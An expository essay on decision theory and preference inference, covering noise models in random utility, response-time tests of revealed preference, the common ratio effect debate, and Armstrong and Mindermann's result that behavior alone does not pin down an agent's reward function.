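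An invented example shows how the violation arises. The choice is between 2 for sure and a coin toss that pays 1 or 4. The utility of m is m^α/α, where dividing by α keeps more money better when α is negative. The lower α is, the more the person dislikes risk. With a logistic curve and a rationality parameter of 10, someone with an α of −2 takes the sure amount 80 percent of the time. Someone with an α of −9, who dislikes risk far more, takes it only 63 percent of the time. The utilities are closer together at −9, so the same noise reverses more choices.

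A modeler who sees the person take the sure amount 63 percent of the time also can't tell how much she dislikes risk, because an α of −0.28 predicts that rate too. If the noise is in α instead, she takes the sure amount whenever her α at that moment is below zero. For a given spread of α, a lower average then always leads to more sure choices.

The result depends on the scale of utility here too. If the modeler rescales each person's utilities so that 1 has a utility of 0 and 4 has a utility of 1, the sure amount leads by 0.30 when α is −2 and by 0.50 when α is −9, so the more cautious person chooses it more often, as she should. The problem comes from adding the same noise to utilities measured in arbitrary units, so a modeler can also fix it by choosing better units. The title of one comment, *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model. A comment on Apesteguia and Ballester (2018)*, shows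 that some researchers still defend the usual models.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose to get around Proposition 1 by recording how long each choice takes. They rely on the chronometric function, a regularity in which people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. A 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer found this even when people only had to say which of two numbers was larger, and other studies have found it with favorite colors and gambles.

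In their model, the time a choice takes depends on the utility gap at that moment, including the random part. The larger the gap in either direction, the faster the choice. The modeler doesn't need to know how many seconds a choice takes at a given gap.

Theorem 1 gives the resulting test. Let p be the share of occasions on which the person picks x, and let F_x(t) be the share of those choices that she makes within time t. F_y(t) is the same for y. The data reveal a preference for x if

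p·F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_y(t) for every time t

The condition means that if all her choices started at the same moment, the number of x choices made so far would never fall below the number of y choices. If it is also higher at some point, the preference is strict. When p is one half, her choices of y must be at least as slow as her choices of x across the whole distribution of response times. As p rises, the condition allows choices of y to be somewhat faster.

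The proof is short. Let V be the lead of x over y on a given occasion, negative when y leads, and let c be the gap that takes exactly time t. She picks x within time t when V is at least c, and y within time t when V is at most −c. The condition therefore means that V is at least as likely to be above c as below −c, for every positive c. The average of V can be written as

average of V = ∫₀^∞ [P(V ≥ c) − P(V ≤ −c)] dc

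If the condition holds, the expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get the same result by comparing V with a distribution that is symmetric around zero.

The test can rule out the two-block model for the tea drinker. In that model, coffee leads by more than 1 on eight ninths of the afternoons when she picks it, and tea never leads by that much. Out of 100 afternoons, about 27 of her 30 coffee choices would be faster than her fastest tea choice. If her coffee choices are no faster than her tea choices, this model is wrong, and so is every other model of its kind that gives coffee the higher utility.

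### The test applied to the lottery

The test is inconclusive for the lottery. The table shows the cumulative number of choices made, out of 100, assuming for illustration that a choice with a gap of v takes 1/v seconds.

| Time | Lottery | Sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 | 0 |
| 1.5 seconds | 23 | 23 |
| 2 seconds | 26 | 37 |
| 4 seconds | 33 | 50 |
| No limit | 40 | 60 |

The lottery is ahead early because the largest gaps all favor it, but the sure amount is ahead later. Neither option stays level or ahead throughout, so the data reveal no preference. A different chronometric function would change the times but not the order of the choices. The test avoids the mistake of the modeler who assumed symmetry, but it doesn't detect the lottery's 0.05 advantage.

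The table also assumes that her speed follows utility on the first scale, where 1 always has a utility of 1. If it followed the second scale, the largest gaps would favor the sure amount, and she would choose it 42 times before first choosing the lottery. The sure amount would then be ahead throughout, and the test would reveal a preference for it. So response times, unlike choices alone, are evidence about which scale is right, but only if equal speed means an equal gap in utility, whatever her mood and whichever option she picks.

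A similar assumption is needed when the data come from many people who each choose once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a revealed preference for x then means that x gives the group more total utility. This requires comparing different people's utilities, which economists have long found difficult. The model uses response times to make the comparison, and some people may be slower than others as long as their slowness is unrelated to their preferences.

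Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any symmetric model with a chronometric function produces data that pass the test, so a modeler who assumes logistic or normal noise will get the same ranking from the test as from the model. The same is true of the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions. In that model, noisy evidence for the two options accumulates, tending to drift toward the better one, until it reaches a threshold for one of them.

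The test might also help with circles like the one in the previous section. A model with skewed noise might produce all three majorities, which no model with symmetric noise could, but at most two of them can pass the test. If A over B and B over C passed, the majority for C over A would be misleading.

But with only two options, any combination of choices and response times fits some model of this kind. Data from a single pair of options therefore can't disprove the chronometric assumption, just as they couldn't test a link function.

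### How well the method predicts

The 2021 *Journal of Political Economy* version of *Time Will Tell* applies its method to data on choices between snacks, and its abstract calls the accuracy of the predictions remarkable. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) reports that the method correctly predicted 80.7 percent of choices between pairs that the researchers had not used to infer the preferences. Its predictions of choice frequencies were off by 23.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for an earlier analysis of the same data with a drift-diffusion model.

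These predictions assume symmetric noise and use a reference option. Suppose a person usually picks tea over water and juice over water, where water is the reference option. If the noise can vary between pairs, how often she picks each drink doesn't show whether she likes tea or juice better. The method finds the time by which she has picked tea on half of all occasions. With symmetric noise, tea's lead over water is above its average on exactly half of the occasions, and those are her fastest choices of tea. The slowest of these choices therefore shows how long she takes when tea's lead is average. If the time for juice is longer, juice's average lead over water is smaller, and she should prefer tea to juice.

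Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this on two existing sets of choices between lotteries. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 each. The method correctly predicted 76 percent of the held-out choices in the first set and 72 percent in the second. They compared it with four standard models, each combining one of two formulas for the utility of money with noise in either the utilities or the taste for risk. None of these models correctly predicted more than 60 percent in either set.

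The gap is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the response times. The standard models have to describe a person's tastes with a single number for her attitude to risk, while the new method can rank the lotteries in any order. A fairer comparison would rank the lotteries by how often each was chosen over the reference lottery, which requires neither a utility formula nor response times.

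The results for choice frequencies are more mixed. Predicting frequencies with the method requires assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair. Under this assumption, at least one standard model did better than the method in each set, though the difference in the second set was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With one formula for utility, moving the noise from the utilities to the taste for risk increased the average error from 14 to 38 percentage points in the first set and reduced it from 40 to 19 in the second. So the data don't support one kind of noise over the other in general. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that assumptions about noise may sometimes matter more than assumptions about the utility function.

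These predictions all assume symmetry, so they don't test Theorem 1, which was meant to work without that assumption. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied the theorem to the kind of lotteries discussed in the next section, and it revealed a preference in almost 90 percent of cases. This shows that the test is often usable, but not that the preferences it identifies are correct.

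The condition is also hard to test in practice because it has to hold at every moment, including right at the start. Suppose the tea drinker takes equally long to choose tea and coffee, apart from chance variation. With unlimited data tea would pass the test, since she picks it more often. But if a modeler counts her ten choices in order of speed, tea stays level or ahead throughout only five times in eight. With 70 teas and 30 coffees the chance is 58 percent, so more data doesn't help, because one coffee chosen faster than every tea is enough to fail the test. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani fit smooth curves to the recorded times, and applying Theorem 1 requires something similar. The modeler therefore also has to decide how much to smooth.

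### Habit, conflict and the value of time

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) make an economic argument against the chronometric assumption. They assume that time is valuable and that thinking longer improves a decision. Their model predicts that people will choose quickly between nearly equal options, because it hardly matters which one they pick. They acknowledge that two earlier findings appear to conflict with their model. In some studies, people took longer to choose between lotteries with similar utilities, and longer decisions were associated with more errors.

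Alós-Ferrer and colleagues plausibly answer that a person doesn't know in advance that two options are nearly equal and needs time to find out. The evidence seems to support this when easy choices are compared with hard ones. But Theorem 1 relies on a more specific assumption, that when a person chooses between the same two options on different occasions, the faster choices reflect a larger gap in utility at that moment. Nobody can check this directly, because the gap at a given moment can't be observed.

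People can also be slow or fast for other reasons. Someone whose doctor has told her to drink less coffee may hesitate for a long time before picking tea and still be far happier with tea. Her hesitation comes from a conflict between two strong considerations, but under the model it implies near indifference. Researchers have disputed how to interpret fast choices too, for example in studies of whether generosity is intuitive. *Error Prone Inference from Response Time* criticizes such inferences in public-good games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool.

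Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention impulses as a complication, and note that response times can include time for reading or for thinking through consequences. An impulse such as a habit could make the test's result misleading. Suppose that on 60 afternoons out of 100 the tea drinker grabs a tea bag within a second, without thinking. On the other 40 she stops to think, and picks coffee 30 times and tea 10 times. Tea is ahead at every moment and finishes at 70 to 30, so the test reveals a strict preference for tea, even though she picks coffee three times out of four when she thinks about it. A modeler who left out all choices made within a second would find coffee ahead by 30 to 10, but would first have to decide that those choices don't reflect what she wants.

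## Whether the common ratio effect is error or preference

Economists have argued for decades about whether the common ratio effect, an inconsistency in choices between gambles, reflects noise or preference. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about error.

### The 1979 lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the effect as a thought experiment in 1953. The best-known version comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who gave people these two choices in 1979:

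| | Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| Scaled-down pair | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

The scaled-down pair divides both chances by four. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) counts this among the earliest experimental demonstrations of the effect.

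Expected utility theory forbids the switch. It assumes that a person multiplies the utility of each prize by its chance and picks the option with the higher total. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, she takes the sure amount when

u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 · u(3,000) > 0.2 · u(4,000)

which is the condition for taking the safer option in the scaled-down pair. The theory also has an intuitive argument on its side. Imagine a draw that ends with nothing three times in four, and otherwise gives the person whatever she picked from the original pair. Her chances are then exactly those of the scaled-down pair. Since her pick makes no difference when the draw ends with nothing, it seems she should pick as she would without the draw.

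Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory instead, in which people replace chances with decision weights. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulate a version in which the utility of an amount x is x^0.8 and the weight of a chance p is

w(p) = p^0.7 / (p^0.7 + (1 − p)^0.7)^(1/0.7)

Under this formula, an 80 percent chance counts as 68 percent, 25 percent as 29, and 20 percent as 26. If the utility of 3,000 is set at 1, the sure amount in the 1979 lotteries has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.85. In the scaled-down pair, the riskier option has the higher value, 0.32 to 0.29. The formula therefore accounts for the switch as a preference, without any error.

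### How far noise can shrink a majority

Noise alone can produce part of the effect. Suppose a group of identical people prefer the sure amount and err according to a logistic curve. An 80 percent majority implies a utility gap of 1.39. Under expected utility, dividing the chances by four also divides the gap by four, to 0.35. If the noise stays the same, the majority shrinks to 59 percent (58 with normal noise). Expected utility with this noise model therefore predicts a fall from 80 to 59 percent, which looks like a mild common ratio effect.

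Other noise models predict no fall. Under constant error, people go wrong equally often in both pairs, so a share of 80 percent in the first pair would still be 80 percent in the second. The share also stays the same if the noise is in people's tastes, because someone whose utilities vary from day to day still ranks the options the same way in both pairs on any given day.

In a group of identical people who prefer the safer option, symmetric noise can't push the share choosing it below 50 percent, but real groups are mixed. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that we can learn little about preferences from the classic experiments without strong assumptions about noise. The appendix to their earlier draft (2022) works out how low the safer option's share in the scaled-down pair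 can go in a mixed group. Suppose 80 percent of people always take the sure amount but choose at random in the scaled-down pair, while the other 20 percent always take the riskier option. The safer option's share then falls from 80 to 40 percent, even though everyone maximizes expected utility apart from noise.

The table gives the limits for a first share of 80 percent. The row for a mixed group with logistic noise comes from an additional calculation.

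| Assumption about noise, if everyone maximizes expected utility | Share choosing the safer option in the scaled-down pair |
|---|---|
| Constant error, or noise in tastes | 80% |
| Logistic, same spread in both pairs, identical people | 59% |
| Logistic, same spread in both pairs, mixed group | 56% or more |
| Symmetric, any spread, identical people | 50% or more |
| Symmetric, any spread, mixed group, everyone errs at least as often in the scaled-down pair | 40% or more |
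| Symmetric, any spread, mixed group, no other restriction | 30% or more |

The observed 35 percent fits only the last row. To reach the 30 percent limit, people who prefer the safer options must be certain about the original pair and choose at random in the scaled-down pair, while people who prefer the riskier options do the opposite. It is hard to see why noise would work this way. The 40 percent limit is easier to defend, since the standard error in a sample of 100 would be about five percentage points and chance could explain the gap between 40 and 35 percent. But the people who prefer the sure amount would still have to be certain about one pair and choose at random in the other.

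### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 online participants for values. In one question they asked, in effect, what sure amount is as good as an 80 percent chance of $30. In another they asked what amount would make a 20 percent chance of getting it as good as a 16 percent chance of $30. An expected utility maximizer gives the same answer to both, because the second only divides both chances by five. Someone with a common ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second, because the riskier lottery appeals to her more when the chances are small.

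McGranaghan and colleagues used five different chances of winning and three ratios (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), and concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. According to their appendix, the second answer was lower on average in 12 of the 15 combinations of chance and ratio, the opposite of what the effect requires.

One of the three exceptions was the combination closest to Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, which made the common ratio effect famous. The results for this combination give some support for the effect. The average answer rose from $19.54 to $20.55, and 140 people gave a higher second answer while 104 gave a lower one. Prospect theory, fitted to the participants' answers to the first kind of question, predicted a rise of nearly $8. When the participants instead named the top prize that would make the two options equal, 174 gave answers in the direction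 of the effect and 79 in the opposite direction.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about noise in the answers. Comparing average answers is valid if the noise is additive and averages zero. Counting how many people give a higher second answer is valid if the noise in the two answers is jointly symmetric around the same point, which makes a spurious rise as likely as a spurious fall.

Noise in utilities doesn't satisfy the first condition unless utility is proportional to money. Suppose an expected utility maximizer's utility is the square root of money, and she misjudges a lottery's utility by 0.2, too high or too low equally often. Her true answer to both questions is $19.20. To the first she says $20.99 or $17.49, which averages $19.24. In the second, an amount paid with a 20 percent chance has only a fifth of its utility, so the same error changes the utility of the amount she names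 by five times as much. She says $28.96 or $11.44, which averages $20.20. The rise of 96 cents is about as large as the observed one, though she has no common ratio preference.

McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it can't explain their main result because it raises the second answer, and most of the averages fell. It also doesn't affect the count of people in this example, so it doesn't account for the difference between 140 and 104.

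The same participants then chose between lotteries like the ones they had valued. If noise is responsible for the common ratio effect, the effect should reverse when people value the sure amount less than the gamble, because lowering the chances shrinks the majority for the gamble toward half. One group of 76 chose between $4 for sure and a 20 percent chance of $30, and they had valued that gamble at about $10. Only 39 percent took the $4. When McGranaghan and colleagues divided the chances by five, to 20 percent for $4 and 4 percent for $30, 59 percent took the safer option. The effect reversed as predicted, but the share choosing the safer option rose past half, perhaps by chance.

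Another group of 79 chose between $20 and an 80 percent chance of $30, which they had valued at almost exactly $20, so noise should have had little effect in either direction. Yet 65 percent took the sure amount, and only 41 percent took the safer option in the scaled-down pair. Noise seems to account for some of the common ratio effects in these data, and preference for others.

### Comparing majorities

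Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations are no more reliable than choices. They prove that, if the chance of winning is above one half, an expected utility maximizer with suitable utilities and noise can produce any pair of average answers. With square-root utility, for example, noise that is symmetric around zero can put the average answer for an 80 percent chance of $30 anywhere between $19.20 and $38.40. They also show that, if the errors in the two answers are correlated in the right way, the second answer can be higher any proportion of the time. The valuation test therefore needs an assumption that nobody has checked, although these results don't show that real errors behave this way.

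They propose going back to choices and checking only whether the majority switches. By this test, a fall from 80 to 59 percent is consistent with expected utility, but a fall from 80 to 35 percent isn't. The test makes a weaker assumption, that people choose the option with the higher expected utility at least half the time. Logistic, normal and constant-error noise all satisfy it, and so do some models with symmetric noise in how people perceive the probabilities.

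The test finds the effect fairly often. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reexamined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find that the majority switches in the expected direction in 41 percent of those designs and in the opposite direction in 7 percent. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, both figures are 10 percent.

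Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference to the choice of lotteries. They simulated a prospect theory chooser without noise on 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances, and its choice switched in only 10.5 percent of them. In most combinations, one option is so much better than the other that dividing the chances doesn't change the choice. Blavatskyy and colleagues also find that the effect depends on the design and is more likely when the ratio is low. This explains well why the effect is scarce in the newer experiments, but not why the reverse effect is equally common, since the simulated chooser never shows it.

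A more serious weakness is that most of these experiments ask each person only once, so the majorities are of a group rather than of one person's repeated choices. In the mixed group described earlier, the share choosing the safer option fell from 80 to 40 percent. The majority test would count this as a violation of expected utility, although people in the group violate it only by error. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for every such group almost never rejects expected utility. In their simulation of noisy prospect theory choices, that test rejected it in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. This is a strong argument against the permissive test, but the majority test can still give false alarms. Using it on group data also requires assuming that the people in the group mostly share a preference.

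They also question whether noise should be able to shrink a majority at all. The model they find most natural, random expected utility, puts the noise in tastes, so any difference between the two shares, including a fall from 80 to 59 percent, counts against expected utility. A modeler who puts the noise in utilities and one who puts it in tastes can therefore agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether the results refute expected utility.

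### New evidence on valuations

Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, directly tested whether noise in valuations is unbiased. They asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four formats, two in terms of money and two in terms of chances. Unbiased noise should produce the same average ranking in every format, but each format produced a different pattern. When participants valued lotteries as amounts of money paid with a 20 percent chance, they favored the riskier lottery at low chances and the safer one at high chances. When they valued them as chances of winning $30, the pattern reversed.

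Shubatt and Yang conclude that this bias does not invalidate the valuation test. In their model, the bias comes from the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a price. McGranaghan and colleagues' two questions are equally difficult in this sense, so the bias should affect both answers equally and leave the difference between them informative.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, the original team (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) collected valuations from 2,102 participants for 20 combinations of chances and ratios. This time they did find a common ratio preference, which grows as the ratio falls and disappears at the two largest ratios. They reached the same conclusions from choices between lotteries, which they selected so that the effects of noise would roughly cancel out.

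The 2024 data only partly fit this pattern. At the lowest ratio, 0.2, average answers leaned toward the effect when the chance of winning was 80 percent, but clearly away from it at 10, 20 and 90 percent. Still, the follow-up is more than twice as large, and it uses the same method, so doubts about valuations can't explain why its conclusion differs.

### Repeated choices and response times

In a 2024 Zurich working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students make 198 choices each, with 18 pairs of lotteries repeated 11 times, and recorded how long each choice took. In one pair, students chose between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80 percent chance of 21. In the partner pair, both chances were a quarter as large. Repetition removes the problem of mixed groups, because the researchers can look for a switch in each person separately.

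Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the response-time test from the previous section, which reveals a preference when one option stays level or ahead at every moment. The table counts the students whose preferences the test revealed in both the original pair and the scaled-down pair. The numbers of switches follow from the percentages and test statistics they report.

| Lottery set | Students with both preferences revealed | Common ratio effect | Reverse effect |
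|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94 | 55 | 6 |
| II | 95 | 59 | 8 |
| III | 97 | 45 | 9 |

They conclude that noise can't explain the effect. They assume that the noise in utility averages zero in each pair, and that a faster choice means a larger gap in utility at that moment. The noise needn't be symmetric or have the same spread in both pairs, so the conclusion covers most of the noise models in this dispute.

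But the theorem applies to a person's true choice frequencies and response times, and 11 choices give only a rough estimate of these. The expected utility maximizer with logistic noise picks the sure amount 80 percent of the time and the safer scaled-down option 59 percent of the time. In 11 choices from the scaled-down pair, she has a 28 percent chance of picking the riskier option more often than the safer one. Her response times would keep some of these records from counting as a revealed preference, but probably not all.

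For people closer to indifference, the chance of a misleading majority approaches 50 percent, so some of the switches in the table are probably false. But 59 and 62 percent of the students switched toward risk in the first two sets, more than even this extreme case would produce on average, and the reverse effect was rare. The study is good evidence that many people have a common ratio preference for lotteries like these, though the true share may be lower than the share in the table.

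Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use their test to question the symmetry assumption behind the valuation count. Symmetric noise should always meet the test's condition, but the condition failed in 10.5 percent of cases in this experiment and in 23 to 43 percent in three others. This is weak evidence of skew, because chance alone often causes failures in a limited sample. They also point out that noise in choices and noise in valuations may differ, so the failures are little evidence about valuations in any case.

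### Equal and unequal error variances

The calculation that lowered the majority from 80 percent to 59 percent assumed that the noise has the same spread in both pairs. If the spread shrinks in proportion to the chances, the majority stays at 80 percent. If the spread is four times as large in the scaled-down pair as in the original, the majority falls to 52 percent. A modeler who lets the spread vary can therefore reconcile expected utility with a much wider range of results.

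Economists ran into this problem long before the current dispute. Hey and Orme (1994) compared expected utility with its generalizations on experimental data, and researchers still cite their work as evidence that people choose inconsistently. As mentioned in the first section, Buschena and Zilberman (2000) then reported that, on one set of risky choices, rival theories beat expected utility only if the errors are assumed to have equal variances.

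This doesn't establish that expected utility is true, since a model with adjustable variances can fit violations that come from preferences. Equal variances are no safer as a default, though. The Zurich students had a revealed preference in 93 percent of pairs with a sure amount and 86 percent of pairs without one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that sure amounts are easier to evaluate, which would make choices involving them less noisy. But expected utility predicts smaller utility gaps in the scaled-down pairs, which would lower that percentage even if the noise were the same.

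### What an adviser should recommend

Suppose a woman has faced each of Kahneman and Tversky's pairs ten times. She took the sure 3,000 eight times and the 25 percent chance of 3,000 four times. An adviser now has to buy her one ticket, either the 25 percent chance of 3,000 or the 20 percent chance of 4,000.

An adviser who reads the switch as noise fits expected utility with a logistic curve. In the best fit, the safer option's utility is higher by 1.14 in the original pair and by a quarter of that in the scaled-down pair. The fit predicts that she picks the safer ticket in the scaled-down pair 57 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance that she would pick it four times or fewer in ten is about one in five. This adviser buys the 25 percent chance of 3,000, because her choices in the original pair are stronger evidence than her nearly even split in the scaled-down pair.

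An adviser who reads the switch as preference buys her the 20 percent chance of 4,000, which she picked six times out of ten. Her own choices are too few to show whether the switch is preference or error, so the adviser has to rely on evidence about other people. For lotteries like these, with a high chance of winning and a ratio of one quarter, the Zurich experiment, the 2026 valuations and the frequency of majority switches in older experiments all support preference. The 4,000 ticket is therefore the better guess. Noise would be a more plausible explanation if the second pair had only slightly smaller chances than the first, since the 2026 valuations show no common ratio preference at the largest ratios.

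The 4,000 ticket could pay out in two stages, first a draw that she survives one time in four and then an 80 percent chance of the prize. If she survives the first draw, she faces the original pair, and eight times out of ten she would rather have 3,000 for sure. This makes the preference reading awkward, because the adviser who follows it has bought a ticket that she will probably want to exchange whenever it can still win.

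The switch could be a stable pattern and still be a mistake. Suppose prospect theory describes her choices, with the utilities and weights given earlier, and the adviser thinks the weights are misjudgments of the chances. With her utilities and the true chances, the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 1.007 times as much as the sure 3,000. He would therefore recommend the chance of 4,000 in both pairs, including the one where she turns it down eight times out of ten. Response times can't show whether he is right, because a person can misjudge chances just as quickly and consistently as she can act on a preference.

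## The theorem that one pattern of behavior fits any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. The shared cards are 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has played this hand very confidently. Alice must either fold or call, and either choice ends the hand.

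Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because Bob is so unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either one if she holds the corresponding belief.

An observer who knew either Alice's beliefs or her goal could work out the other from the call. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that beliefs are easier to infer when the modeler can treat the reward as known, as with a server who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. When neither is known, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even complete knowledge of Alice's behavior would not reveal her goal, unless the observer also makes assumptions about how her goal leads to her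 actions.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. Her reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, with higher numbers for what she wants more. Her planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which is a full description of what she does in every situation. The planner includes everything that comes between her wants and her actions, such as reasoning, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if they produce the policy she actually follows:

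p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy and can therefore predict everything she will do. The observer would then learn nothing from more observation, so any remaining uncertainty about R can't come from a lack of data. They use deterministic policies but note that the setup can also represent pseudo-random behavior and behavior that depends on the past.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof, which they call trivial, takes one line. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will produce π whatever the reward function is. The lottery section included a similar result, in which noise of unrestricted shape could reconcile any choice frequencies with any preference. Theorem 1 also states that any planner capable of producing the policy will produce it for some reward function.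 So a person's behavior rules out no reward functions and few planners.

Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid the problem. To update on her behavior, an observer needs the probability of that behavior for each reward function, and this is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

The formula requires P(p), an advance judgment of how likely each kind of planner is. Later work sometimes omits this qualification. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that it is impossible to infer preferences from behavior alone. That is correct only if "alone" means without any assumptions about planning.

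### How much an AI could get wrong

An AI system that acts for someone without knowing her reward function may do badly by her. Its regret is the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. One of the reviewers, whose comments appear in NIPS's reviews of the paper (2018), said that this part of the paper added little to the 2017 theorem. (NIPS is the machine-learning conference that published the paper.)

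Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. If the system's policy falls short of the best by x, its regret is x and it beats the worst by M − x. Reversing every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the system's regret becomes M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, the regret is at least M/2 under at least one of the two reward functions.

Suppose an assistant can decide whether Alice wins or loses one hand, and the outcome she wants has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of −1. Choosing either outcome risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever outcome she wants, and no other strategy guarantees less. That guarantee is for the worst case. An assistant that is 99 percent sure Alice wants money can let her win with an expected regret of 0.02, but its confidence has to rest partly on something other than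 her behavior.

### Five explanations of one habit

Suppose a woman uses two drinks machines. At machine 1 the left button gives tea and the right button coffee, and at machine 2 the buttons are reversed. She always presses left. The table lists five planner–reward pairs compatible with this policy. The last two columns show which button an assistant who accepted each explanation would press for her.

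| What she wants | How she chooses | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea (1 for tea, −1 for coffee) | Finds the better button at machine 1 and presses the same one at machine 2 | Left | Right |
| Coffee (−1 for tea, 1 for coffee) | Finds the worse button at machine 1 and presses the same one at machine 2 | Right | Left |
| Nothing (0 for everything) | Presses left whatever the reward | Either | Either |
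| To press left (1 for left, 0 for right) | Takes the action with the highest reward | Left | Left |
| Not to press left (−1 for left, 0 for right) | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Right | Right |

The tea explanation, which most people would find natural, is that she wants tea, learned the buttons at machine 1, and presses left at machine 2 out of habit. The coffee explanation in the next row reverses both the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so reversing both leaves the behavior unchanged.

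The other three pairs, which they call degenerate, exist for any policy. The indifferent planner outputs the policy whatever the reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The last row reverses both parts of the greedy pair.

The assistant's advice covers all four possible combinations of buttons. Her choices could also have an ordinary explanation if she wants coffee. If she learned the buttons at machine 2, where left gives coffee, she might be pressing left at machine 1 out of habit. Knowing which machine she used first would help, but only if we assume that habits begin as ways of getting what a person wants.

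### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists usually deal with problems like this by using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

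The degenerate pairs are among the simplest of all pairs compatible with a policy (Proposition 7). The proof starts with the shortest program for any compatible pair. A little extra code applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A little more turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by combining a reward of 1 for following the policy with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

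How much longer depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a reasonable language, which they define as one where steps like those in the proof add no more than c to the length, where c is a number that seems low enough. The restriction is fair because these steps are short in any ordinary language. Choosing a language in which human wants are easy to describe would already build in assumptions about those wants.

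Reversing both the planner and the reward also changes the length by at most c (Proposition 8), so a person's real reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

These two propositions don't show that Occam's razor would pick the wrong pair. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit in its program. If the sensible pair were the shortest, and a degenerate pair took 100 bits more, the sensible pair would start out about 10³⁰ times as probable. So two programs of similar length can have very different probabilities. The reviewer who questioned the regret bound made a related complaint about the submitted draft, which set no upper limit on its constant.

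The reversed reward might take only a few more bits to describe, or it might take fewer. Engineers describe the same task either as maximizing a reward or as minimizing a cost. In a language whose standard search finds the lowest number, the shorter program may describe a person as minimizing costs. An AI system that then treated those costs as rewards would do the opposite of what that person wants.

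The case against Occam's razor therefore depends largely on whether sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are but don't prove it, and they label the claim Conjecture 9.

One of their arguments is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about mistakes. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. A sensible pair has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also lets us calculate how much reward she loses through each mistake, which is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs.

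They also argue that judgments about mistakes vary too much for the policy to determine them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answers to the Allais paradox, which is closely related to the common ratio effect. Some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, without finding one.

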